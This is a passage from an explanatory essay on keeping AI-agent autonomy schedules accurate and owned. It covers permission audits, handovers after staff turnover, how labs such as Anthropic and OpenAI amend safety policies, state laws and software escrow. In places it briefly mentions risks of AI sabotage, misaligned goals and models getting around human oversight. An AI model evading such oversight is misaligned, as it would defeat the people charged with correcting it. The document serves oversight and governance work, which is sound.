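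An autonomy level can change meaning, as Knight's flag did. Suppose a company renumbers its levels so that level 2, which used to mean engineers read every change, now means they read one in five. A server that missed the update would apply the old rule, which is harmless. If the renumbering went the other way, that server would give the agent more freedom than anyone had approved. Companies should retire old numbers or names instead of reusing them. Knight's attempted repair also shows that restoring the previous version of the software may not make it safer, so a demotion should put the agent into a specific restricted mode that engineers have recently tested.

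### Keeping the document and the software in step

Every permission in the software should list the identifier and version of the schedule entry that justifies it. An engineer who finds a permission can then look up why it exists, and the promotion routine can reject any new permission that lacks an identifier.

Chromium enforces a similar rule for its flags. An older version of *Flag ownership* explains that the rule was needed because the browser had about 600 flags, many of them obsolete, and they often kept old code available to run, as Knight's flag did. Chromium now requires every flag to have an owner, and a flag that never expires needs a written reason and approval. The automated tests in *flags_test_helpers.cc* (2020) fail if a flag has no entry, if an entry has no owner, or if a permanent flag is not on the approved list.

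These tests have limits that an autonomy schedule would share. They check that an owner's email address looks like an address, but an engineer who left years ago would pass. They also examine the source code, while Knight's fault was on one running server. A company therefore needs a regular comparison, perhaps weekly, between the schedule and the levels actually in force on every machine:

| What the comparison finds | Possible cause | Response |
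|---|---|---|
| A permission with no entry | Somebody changed a setting by hand or deleted the entry | Require human approval again and alert the deciding authority |
| An entry with no permission | Somebody removed the permission but left the entry | Mark the entry as withdrawn and keep its reasons |
| Different levels in the two places | An update missed a server, or nobody recorded a demotion | Apply the stricter level until somebody finds the cause |

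A program can make this comparison, but a person should check the results before deleting anything. In *Cleanup abandoned flags*, Ambard (2026) reported finding about 170 Chromium entries whose flags no longer existed. An earlier attempt to find them automatically had removed the entry for a flag still in use, because the code referred to that flag indirectly.

A permission with no entry shouldn't go undetected until the weekly comparison. The permission check can catch it when the agent first tries to use it, block the action and raise an alarm. The alarm has to reach a named person, or a deputy if that person is away, who must respond by a deadline. If it goes to a group mailbox, it could easily be left without action, as Knight's 97 emails were.

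## Giving the schedule an owner and handing it over

An alarm sent to a named person works only while somebody holds that person's job and understands the schedule. AI developers often change such jobs. Since 2024, OpenAI has dissolved three teams that worked on the long-term dangers or the purpose of its technology, and it reorganized a fourth in 2026.

### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

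OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on ways to control AI systems far more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's complaint. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, said some of the remaining staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. OpenAI also set up a committee to advise on critical safety and security decisions.

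OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied how prepared the company and the world were for AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Meyer (2024) reported in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team at the same time, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Brundage wrote that the staff would join other teams and that some projects would go to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI had created a month earlier to promote its stated mission of benefiting all of humanity.

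OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted about sixteen months. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams. In February, Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the reassignments. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed the chief futurist among the executives who were leaving. After the team was disbanded, colleagues therefore had about six months to ask its former leader about its work.

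Accounts conflict about what happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving. According to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), the company's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new VP of Research and Safety, and Saachi Jain would temporarily fill Heidecke's post. On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and had made senior staff in existing teams responsible for subjects such as biological and cyber risk.

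The next day, OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of the work by subject. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), a corrected version of an earlier story, says the only change was the departure of Dylan Scandinaro as head of preparedness.

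CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defending the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". This argument is reasonable, because safety staff who work beside the developers are more likely to hear about changes that affect a criterion, such as a new review tool. But if one executive is responsible for both developing a model and judging its safety, fewer people are in a position to insist on an inconvenient criterion.

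None of these reports shows that OpenAI lost a safety criterion or stopped applying one. But even by OpenAI's own account, a schedule that named the head of preparedness as its deciding authority would have had no clear decision-maker by August, because the company mentioned three subject leaders and no new head. Dividing the work by subject can also make it unclear who decides cases that involve more than one subject. If one person at the coding company owns the rules for help pages and another owns those for payments, a payment form on a help page may have two owners or none.

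Other developers lose senior people too. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026, and two xAI co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other that same week, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A company loses whatever only its departing leaders knew, even when their leaving is good for it in other ways. One of Axios' sources described OpenAI's departures as a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders.

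### Ownership that outlasts a person

The schedule owner is the office responsible for interpreting the autonomy schedule and keeping it up to date, whoever holds that office. The owner's job differs from the deciding authority's, although one person can do both. At the coding company, the head of engineering approves promotions and probably wants them, since reviews are expensive. If they also rule on which merges count as harmful, a limit of zero harmful merges offers less protection, so the company would do better to make its head of quality the owner.

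Anthropic has had an office of this kind since the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Williams and Freund list the appointment of a Responsible Scaling Officer among the original commitments that later versions kept. The current policy gives the officer six duties:

- proposing updates to the policy
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models
- reviewing major contracts for consistency with the policy
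- overseeing implementation, including whether it has enough resources
- receiving and dealing with reports of noncompliance
- making judgment calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

The duty to review contracts is easy to overlook. If the coding company's sales staff promise a customer that the agent will update pages within a minute, they have in effect promised to drop human review, and the schedule's owner may find out only afterwards. At Anthropic, staff can also report a concern to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and a complaint about the officer's own conduct must reach at least one member of the board.

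The office has already changed hands once. In 2024 Anthropic announced that Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, would succeed Sam McCandlish, its chief technology officer. Both are co-founders, so we can learn little from this succession about whether someone who wasn't there at the start could take over. The passage that creates the office sets no minimum term or technical qualifications and names no deputy. It also doesn't require the officer to keep a record of judgment calls, which a successor would need more than almost anything else.

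Nuclear operators have a stricter version of this role because they often run plants that another company designed. They modify their plants over the decades, and they need to understand what the original designers intended before they change anything. *Maintaining the Design Integrity of Nuclear Installations Throughout Their Operating Life* (INSAG-19, 2003), a report by an advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency, uses the term *design authority* for the body inside the operating company that is responsible for the safety of the design. The agency's safety standards now require each operator to have one, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Design Knowledge and Design Change Management in the Operation of Nuclear Fleets*.

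The main benefit of a design authority is that knowledge of the design stays with whoever runs the plant. A company that rents its AI agent is in a similar position, because the vendor may know why the agent's limits are where they are, but the company has to decide whether to relax them. Nuclear Engineering International points out that some operators are new or small, and that one that buys a finished plant will find it especially difficult to develop and retain full knowledge of the design. A small company that rents an agent probably can't understand the model in depth either, but it can at least have one employee who understands the criteria well enough to question the vendor's answers.

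The United States government chose a long fixed term for the head of the programme that builds and runs the Navy's reactors. Admiral Hyman Rickover had led the programme for over thirty years when he retired at the start of 1982. On 1 February, President Reagan signed an executive order to preserve the programme's basic structure, policies and practices (PocketLaw, *Section 2511 Naval nuclear propulsion program*). The order requires a director with a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, who serves for eight years (Reagan Library, 1982). The Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy can shorten or extend the term only if both agree. A law of December 2025 keeps the order in force until another law changes it, so a president can't revoke it alone (Counsel Stack, *10 U.S.C. § 6102*, 2025).

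| Arrangement | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent office | Someone resigns and nobody has the right to interpret the rules | The new holder doesn't understand them, or management abolishes the post |
| Design authority | The knowledge stays with an outside builder | The operator is too small to keep up the expertise |
| Long fixed term | Frequent changes of owner, or dismissal after an unwelcome decision | The owner resigns early, or a poor appointment is hard to undo |

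The coding company could combine all three on a small scale by making the head of quality the permanent owner, requiring that person to have reviewed the agent's work, and letting only the board remove the owner in the first three years. Eight years seems too long for an AI developer, since the owner's expertise might by then be in systems that no longer exist.

The company should also require managers, before they dissolve a team, to search the schedule for every duty assigned to it and have another office accept each one in writing. If nobody accepts a duty, any permission that depends on it returns to the stricter level. A careless reorganization then creates extra work immediately, because reviewers have to read more changes until someone takes the duty on.

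### How many people need to understand a criterion

Suppose each person who understands a criterion has a 20 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that one person leaves within three years is then 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If three people understand the criterion and leave independently, the chance that all three leave in that time is 0.488³, or about 12 percent. A long fixed term wouldn't help much, because it protects people from dismissal but doesn't stop them from resigning. At the same yearly rate, only 17 percent of directors would complete eight years.

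With three people, there is also an 87 percent chance that at least one leaves within three years, so the company should expect to do at least one handover. What it does then matters about as much as how many people it started with. The last column of the table assumes that whenever someone leaves, a remaining colleague trains a replacement by the end of the year:

| People who understand the criterion | All gone within three years, no replacements | All gone within three years, with replacements |
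|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 12% | 2% |
| 4 | 6% | 0.5% |

The schedule is as safe with two people who routinely train replacements as with three who don't. In this calculation, the habit doesn't help when only one person knows the schedule, because no colleague remains to train a replacement after that person leaves. A proper handover during the notice period would improve the odds.

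These figures assume that people leave independently of one another, but if management dissolves the team, everyone leaves at once. Suppose that, apart from ordinary resignations, there is a 10 percent chance each year that this happens and the team's members can no longer be reached. The chance of losing all three people within three years, without replacements, rises from 12 to 36 percent. Expanding the team to ten people lowers the risk only to 27 percent, which is the chance that management dissolves the team at some point in the three years. Moving one of the original three to a part of the company that the decision wouldn't affect lowers it further, to 22 percent.

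If a dissolved team's members stay at the company, as Mission Alignment's did at first, they can still answer questions when colleagues know whom to ask. But they no longer practise applying the criterion, and they may become more likely to leave.

Departures can cluster even when no team is dissolved. Kokotajlo, a critic of OpenAI, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety there fell from about 30 to about 16 within several months of 2024. If 30 people each had an independent 20 percent chance of leaving in a year, the chance of losing 14 or more would be about 1 in 1,100. Kokotajlo said that people had given up individually, but they may have had the same reasons, or the chance of leaving may have been much higher than 20 percent that year. In either case the 12 percent figure would have been far too reassuring, so it makes sense to treat it as a best case.

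### A handover in four steps

Suppose the engineer who wrote the help-page criterion has given four weeks' notice. The company has picked a successor and knows from scoring the risks which questions only the engineer can answer.

The first week is for **overlap**, when both people hold the job. The successor reviews the agent's changes with the engineer instead of reading the schedule alone. As they work, the engineer mentions things nobody would think to ask about, such as that the agent's mistakes tend to come in batches after a product launch. If the company hires the successor after the engineer leaves, it can't do this step or the next three.

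In the second week they make **joint decisions on past cases**. The engineer picks 20 old changes, at least half of them borderline, and hides how the company classified them. Each person decides alone, in writing, whether each change was harmful, and then they compare answers. Suppose they disagree about a page that gave the right price but linked to an old refund rule. The engineer counts it as harmful because customers would have followed the link, and adds that reason to the rationale record. Sometimes the engineer will contradict their own decision from a year earlier. That means the criterion never had a settled meaning, and the two of them should choose one.

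Even full agreement on 20 cases shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the two people would disagree on fewer than about 14 percent of similar cases (by the same formula that gave 2,995 merges). Disagreements are more useful, so a week spent only on easy cases is wasted.

In the third week somebody from another team conducts a **recorded interview** about doubts and near misses. An outsider is a good choice because the successor may by now share the engineer's assumptions. Useful questions include:

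- Which number in the entry do you trust least?
- When did the agent nearly do serious harm, and who noticed?
- What would make you restore full review tomorrow?
- Who disagreed with the criterion, and were they partly right?

The question about near misses matters because the log records only the final outcome. If an engineer caught a wrong account number only because they happened to open a page on a phone, the log shows an ordinary correction, not that the usual review missed the mistake. The company should keep the recording with the entry and tell the engineer beforehand who will hear it. People are also less likely to admit doubts if their contract penalizes criticism. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, and the same promise from the company would make this interview more useful.

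The fourth step is **a decision by the successor that the outgoing engineer reviews**. The successor decides a live case and writes down the reasons before the engineer comments. If the engineer speaks first, the company learns only that the successor can agree with an expert. If they still disagree after discussing the case, they record both opinions, and the stricter one applies until the schedule owner rules on the case.

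If no promotion is due that week, the successor can practise a demotion by putting the agent back under full review for an afternoon. This also exercises the rule people are most likely to forget.

Some people leave without notice, and a company may cut off a departing employee's access on the day of a layoff. To guard against this, a deputy in another team can work through a fresh set of past cases with the owner every few months. Each session takes a few hours, and the sessions cover most of the second step in advance. A survival test, in which people who have never met the author use only the records, is still needed because the author is present in these sessions to correct misunderstandings.

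### What studies find about passing on knowledge

Written records are good at preserving facts, rules and any reasons the author thought to include, but they are worse at preserving particular situations, as Mariano noted. Working through past cases recovers some of those situations.

Learning a skill seems to require contact with people who have it. In a 1974 study, Harry Collins, who later wrote about the sapphire measurements, followed laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded using written sources alone, and those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser. This supports the week of reviewing side by side, since noticing a bad change that looks fine is also a skill. The laboratories knew when they had failed because their lasers didn't work, but a new reviewer who misses faults gets no such signal unless the company deliberately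 plants faults to test them.

Conversation can pass on facts and warnings reliably if it has a fixed structure. In 2014 Amy Starmer and colleagues reported on nine hospitals that had introduced a standard way for junior doctors to hand over child patients at a change of shift. The doctors covered the same points in the same order, aloud and in writing, and the doctor taking over repeated the main ones back. Medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable injuries by 30 percent, while the spoken handovers took about as long as before. The study had no control group, and the hospitals also introduced training and other measures, so it isn't clear how much the structure itself contributed. Shift handovers also happen every day and concern the next few hours, whereas an autonomy schedule may get a new owner only once in several years.

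Clear roles and routines preserve who does what and in which order. Rao and Argote's experiment and the university study both found that these roles and routines reduced the effects of turnover. But people can keep following a routine after they have forgotten its purpose.

No study appears to have compared these methods for a safety criterion, or tested the four steps in this order. The reason to combine them is that each seems to preserve something the others miss. A company with time for only one should probably choose the joint decisions on past cases, because they reveal disagreements about what the criterion means while its author can still settle them, and they leave a written record for the next successor.

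In the ambulance study, firms lost most of the experience of employees who left within three months of their departure. If the meaning of a criterion is lost at a similar rate, being able to call the former engineer will help mostly in the first few months. The company could pay for a few hours of the engineer's time each month during that period and schedule the successor's first real promotion decision within it.

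## Changing the criteria on the record

A successor who understands a criterion may still want to change it, sometimes for good reasons. Suppose the coding company's new head of engineering points out that the company changes its model too often for any release to finish the 30-week trial required for unreviewed merges. If the schedule can't change, the manager will probably promote the agent anyway and call it an exception. After a few exceptions, nobody will treat the schedule as a rule. Obeying an outdated rule can also be expensive, as it was with the B61 bomb.

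If the head of engineering can edit the limit in an afternoon, it no longer restrains the person with the strongest reason to get around it. Small edits also compound. Raising the permitted rate of harm by 20 percent four times more than doubles it (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

### The parts of an amendment

Suppose the head of engineering proposes to loosen the limit from 1 harmful merge in 1,000 to 1 in 500. The trial would then need 1,497 clean merges by the same formula and take 15 weeks. An agent right at the old limit would pass this trial about 22 percent of the time, up from 5 percent under the old one.

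The amendment needs a named proposer, a different approver, and a written justification that addresses the reasons already in the rationale record. The new limit would allow about ten bad pages a year instead of five, so the proposer has to find out whether the support staff can handle them. The fact that the trial takes too long doesn't address why the limit was there.

A **comparison** shows the old and new wording side by side, with the practical effect in numbers. It should include the original version as well as the latest one, so that readers can see when small changes have added up to a large one. A **notice period** gives reviewers and customers time to object before the change takes effect.

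Loosening should be slower than tightening, for the same reason that promotion should be slower than demotion. The company might use these rules:

| | Tightening | Loosening |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Any employee | The deciding authority or the schedule owner |
| Approver | The schedule owner | The schedule owner and a board member |
| Written reason | Within a week of the change | Before approval |
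| Comparison | With the latest version | With the latest and the original versions |
| Notice | None | 30 days |
| Trials already under way | The new rule applies | The old rule applies |

The last row prevents the company from moving the limit after seeing how an agent is doing.

Some amendments loosen one requirement and tighten another. The company should split these where it can and use the slower path where it can't. Otherwise, an unrelated concession may pass because it is bundled with a welcome new safeguard. Changes to the amendment rules should also take the slower path.

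The asymmetry may make people hesitate to adopt a stricter rule if they know it will be hard to remove. Giving the rule an expiry date helps, as long as the date is set when the rule is adopted.

### How Anthropic changes its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's policy has the longest public record of amendments of this kind. Unlike an autonomy schedule, it deals mainly with the safeguards that more capable models need, but both raise the same problem of how to change a promise without making it meaningless.

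Under the current version, 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version and record the differences in a change log.

The Trust's role here is weaker than elsewhere in the policy. If Anthropic decides to go ahead with a risky model largely because competitors' models pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. But the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so it could remove the requirement for the Trust's approval without the Trust's consent.

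Anthropic also promises less notice of changes than it used to. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a blog post from October 2024, quotes the amendment rules of the first two major versions. In both, Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. Under version 3.4, it may publish them on the day they take effect, whether they loosen or tighten the policy.

| Version | Main changes | Direction |
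|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First version | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for automating AI research; allows six months between full assessments instead of three; widens the exception for competition | Mixed |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a weapons threshold; divides the research threshold in two; drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one security standard must stop | Looser |
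| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the commitment to pause; adds regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause | Little change |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
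| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrows the research threshold; guarantees unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; requires disclosure of redactions | Mixed |

No newer version had appeared by 2 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

### The commitment to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be incremental, such as adding a safety level or slightly changing its tests. It could imagine a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

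Version 2.0 had a wider exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Despite this footnote, Anthropic introduced version 2.2 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

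Version 3.0 removed that language. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. It therefore turned its most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. It makes no promise to delay in the remaining case, a close race in which some competitor is careless, although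 this is the situation that most concerned it when it rewrote the policy. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it may still pause whenever it thinks it should.

### The threshold for automated research

Version 2.0 introduced a threshold for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or that doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic estimated that effective training compute, which combines computing power with gains in efficiency, had been growing about 35-fold a year. Doubling the pace would therefore mean growth of 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in one year.

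This was precise enough for outsiders to check. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that if spending on computing kept growing at its old rate, the other sources of progress would have to speed up by a factor of 2.7, not 2, to reach that figure. It also warns that a company that waits until it has observed 1,000-fold growth over a year will by then be growing even faster.

Version 2.1 made the two conditions into separate thresholds. Once a model crossed the lower one, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

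Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold. Williams and Freund noted that Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case, although it recommended that the whole industry make a similar argument and might include some of the analysis in its risk reports.

Anthropic narrowed the remaining threshold on 8 July by deciding that steady overall progress would not count. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, when a factor of 2 would have met that part of the definition. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed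 the threshold.

Version 2.2 had similar timing. It excluded sophisticated insiders from Anthropic's stricter security standard eight days before Anthropic first applied that standard to a model, Claude Opus 4.

The timing may be innocent, since people discover the flaws in a definition when they are about to use it. The July change also didn't stop Anthropic from later declaring the threshold met. Zinner quotes a 10 November securities filing in which the company did so based on what it expected from future models. But when a rule is loosened just before it would apply, outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was meant to correct the rule or to avoid it. They wouldn't need to tell the difference if a loosened rule applied only to later decisions.

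### The argument over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, said its biggest change was the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause. He defended the change as an honest correction of a design that had not worked. He argued that keeping the old policy would have meant either a pause that left Anthropic behind less careful developers, or strong pressure to decide that no threshold had been crossed.

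Williams and Freund, giving their own views on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, began with a rather negative view and ended with a more positive one. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the commitment and really pause, keep it and use the exception for competition, or drop it openly and add other measures. They preferred the third because the second would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

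They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and a report that admits high risk while justifying release will not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They suggested promises Anthropic could have kept whatever its competitors did, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability.

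Anthropic employees had described the policy to some critics as binding, and critics said that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specific examples of such promises, and that anyone should have expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically.

The old versions partly support both sides. The board could always amend the policy, and an exception existed from the start, so a careful reader had no grounds for thinking the commitment was permanent. But Anthropic also said in 2023 that it expected mostly incremental updates. Replacing a promise to pause with a recommendation isn't incremental, and Anthropic justified the change by citing a situation that, in its own words, had "not yet arisen". The critics therefore seem right that the change went beyond what Anthropic had led readers to expect, even if Karnofsky is right that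 the new policy is more honest.

The original emergency clause was flawed because it was harder to use than an ordinary amendment. The clause required an imminent catastrophe and consultation with governments, while the board could approve an amendment after consulting only the Trust. Anyone who wanted looser rules would therefore choose to amend. A strict exception protects a commitment only if amending the commitment is at least as hard as using the exception.

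### What the public log can and cannot do

Because Anthropic kept old versions of its policy online, outsiders could reconstruct this history and correct each other. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accused the company of misdescribing one of its original thresholds. An Anthropic employee disagreed, another reader checked the 2023 text and found the employee basically right, and the author withdrew the criticism.

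Anthropic has also used the log to admit failures. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work. The longer interval may well be better, but a company could also extend a deadline just to avoid missing it again, so the reason for the change needs to be on the record.

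The log gives the least detail about the largest changes. Its entry for version 2.0 lists the "most notable changes" but omits the wider exception for competition, which readers could find only by comparing the documents. The policy's entry for version 3.0 is two sentences long, and one of them refers readers to a separate announcement. In May 2026, Anthropic's policy page offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0.

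For a complete rewrite, a table would work better than a marked-up comparison, which would be mostly crossed-out text. Each row would give an old commitment, its new wording or the word "dropped", and the reason. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* comes close to this for the company's safety goals. When Anthropic finished a project on finding weaknesses in its safeguards in October 2026, it archived the original goal with its target date, the test for completion and the "moderate confidence" it had expressed in February.

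Even a perfect log only makes a change visible. It couldn't have stopped the board from adopting version 3.0, and it can't show what employees promised in conversation. It also leaves out rules that a company makes elsewhere. On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described new voluntary measures that Anthropic hopes to formalize over time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model until at least January, and that it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models.

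The delay gives some support to those who argued that Anthropic would slow down without a binding commitment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory, but gave no measure of satisfactory progress. The 14-day wait constrains how Anthropic uses its own AI, much as an entry in an autonomy schedule would. But it appeared in an essay by the chief executive, and the policy's amendment rule doesn't cover essays, so Anthropic could drop it without a board vote or a log entry. Moving such a rule into the schedule, even as a three-month trial, would fix this.

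### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind record changes

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with a version that has a change log in an appendix. An internal safety advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI publicly acknowledges doing so. This provision resembles the exception in Anthropic's version 2.0.

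Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, revised it in February and September 2025, and explained the main changes in blog posts. Such summaries are easier to read than a marked-up text, but they can omit a change that later turns out to matter, as Anthropic's entry for version 2.0 did. Readers of any of these frameworks therefore need the complete old versions as well.

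### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some of these practices mandatory. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to review it at least once a year. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. These duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

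New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow the California law closely, and it has the same annual review and 30-day rule for material changes.

Both laws require a reason for the change, which is the part of an amendment that companies are most likely to skip. But the 30 days start when the change is made, so a developer doesn't have to tell anyone outside beforehand. Neither law requires a comparison with the old text or a slower procedure for loosening it. The developer also decides, at least at first, whether a modification is material.

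The laws only partly cover autonomy criteria. A developer's framework must address the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A criterion for letting a powerful model do research unsupervised could therefore belong in the framework, and loosening it could be a material modification. But neither law requires developers to have criteria for granting autonomy. Both also concern catastrophes, which California defines as incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The coding company's help pages deal with much smaller risks.

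A developer can also keep its voluntary promises in a different document from its legal commitments. Anthropic handles SB 53 in a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the law does. It could therefore drop a promise from the policy without necessarily having to justify the change under California law.

A company that wants an enforceable notice period can put one in its contracts. The coding company could promise its largest customers 30 days' notice before it loosens any criterion that affects them. The notice would give the old and new wording and the reason for the change. Customers who object could ask for human review to continue on their own pages.

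## Placing the schedule in escrow

A customer with a contractual right to notice still relies on the coding company to keep the old wording and send it. If the company closes, or a new manager deletes the files, the customer has nothing to compare the new rules with. Businesses that depend on someone else's software face a similar problem, and many use escrow, in which a neutral third party holds material and hands it over only when agreed events occur.

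### How source-code escrow works

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read and change. They then convert it into object code, which computers run. Vendors usually give customers only the object code. In *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, Raymond compares object code to a restaurant meal and source code to its recipe. If the chef dies, a customer with the recipe can ask another skilled chef to make the dish.

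An escrow contract has three parties: the vendor (the depositor), the customer (the beneficiary) and the escrow agent, which stores the material (the deposit). Baldia, in *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, a practice note for lawyers, describes the usual procedure:

1. The vendor deposits the source code and whatever else a reasonably technical person would need to run, maintain and change the software independently, such as build scripts and specifications.
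2. The vendor sends a new deposit with each release, or perhaps every 60 days if the software is still under development.
3. The agent, or someone better equipped, checks that the deposit is complete and accurate. The contract should settle who pays for this and how long the vendor has to fix any gaps.
4. If the customer believes that a release condition has occurred (an event that obliges the agent to hand over the deposit), it writes to the agent. The agent tells the vendor, usually within five business days, and the vendor usually has 30 days to object.
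5. If the vendor doesn't object in time, the agent hands over the deposit. Otherwise the agent keeps it until the two sides agree, or until an arbitrator or court decides.
6. The customer may then use and modify the code under a licence, often only for its own business. The vendor still owns the code.

Common release conditions include insolvency, a serious breach of contract and the end of support for the product. Baldia also lists a change of control and the layoff of a significant part of the staff who develop or support the software. Either event can leave a company unable to interpret its autonomy schedule or without the authority to apply it, so lawyers already have wording for some of the events that should trigger the schedule's release.

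The usual release procedure would suit an autonomy schedule less well. Release can take about five weeks without an objection, and an objection can delay it until the dispute ends. If nobody pays the agent's fees, the agent can also end the contract, and it then returns the deposit to the depositor. The only outside copy of the schedule would then go back to the company that was about to lose it.

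Vendors mostly agree to escrow because customers insist. According to Raymond, a small vendor may have to choose between accepting escrow and losing a large customer, and some customers use the threat of release as leverage in disputes about support. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says vendors are more willing when they have written software specially for a customer or expect substantial fees. Few people have that kind of power over a company's autonomy schedule, so the company would probably have to place it in escrow voluntarily.

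### Checking that a deposit is usable

Escrow agents sell several levels of verification. At the cheapest level, a technician lists the files with their sizes and hashes, which shows that they are present and lets anyone detect later changes. EscrowTech's *Technical Verification Software & Deposit Verification* gives a price of $295 for each listing or $595 a year. At the next level, an engineer reads the documentation and looks for missing parts. More expensive checks involve rebuilding the software and running it, as Escode's *Software Escrow Testing & Verification* describes. Each level has a rough equivalent for an autonomy schedule:

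| Software check | Equivalent for an autonomy schedule |
|---|---|
| List the files and their hashes | Confirm that every document has arrived and opens |
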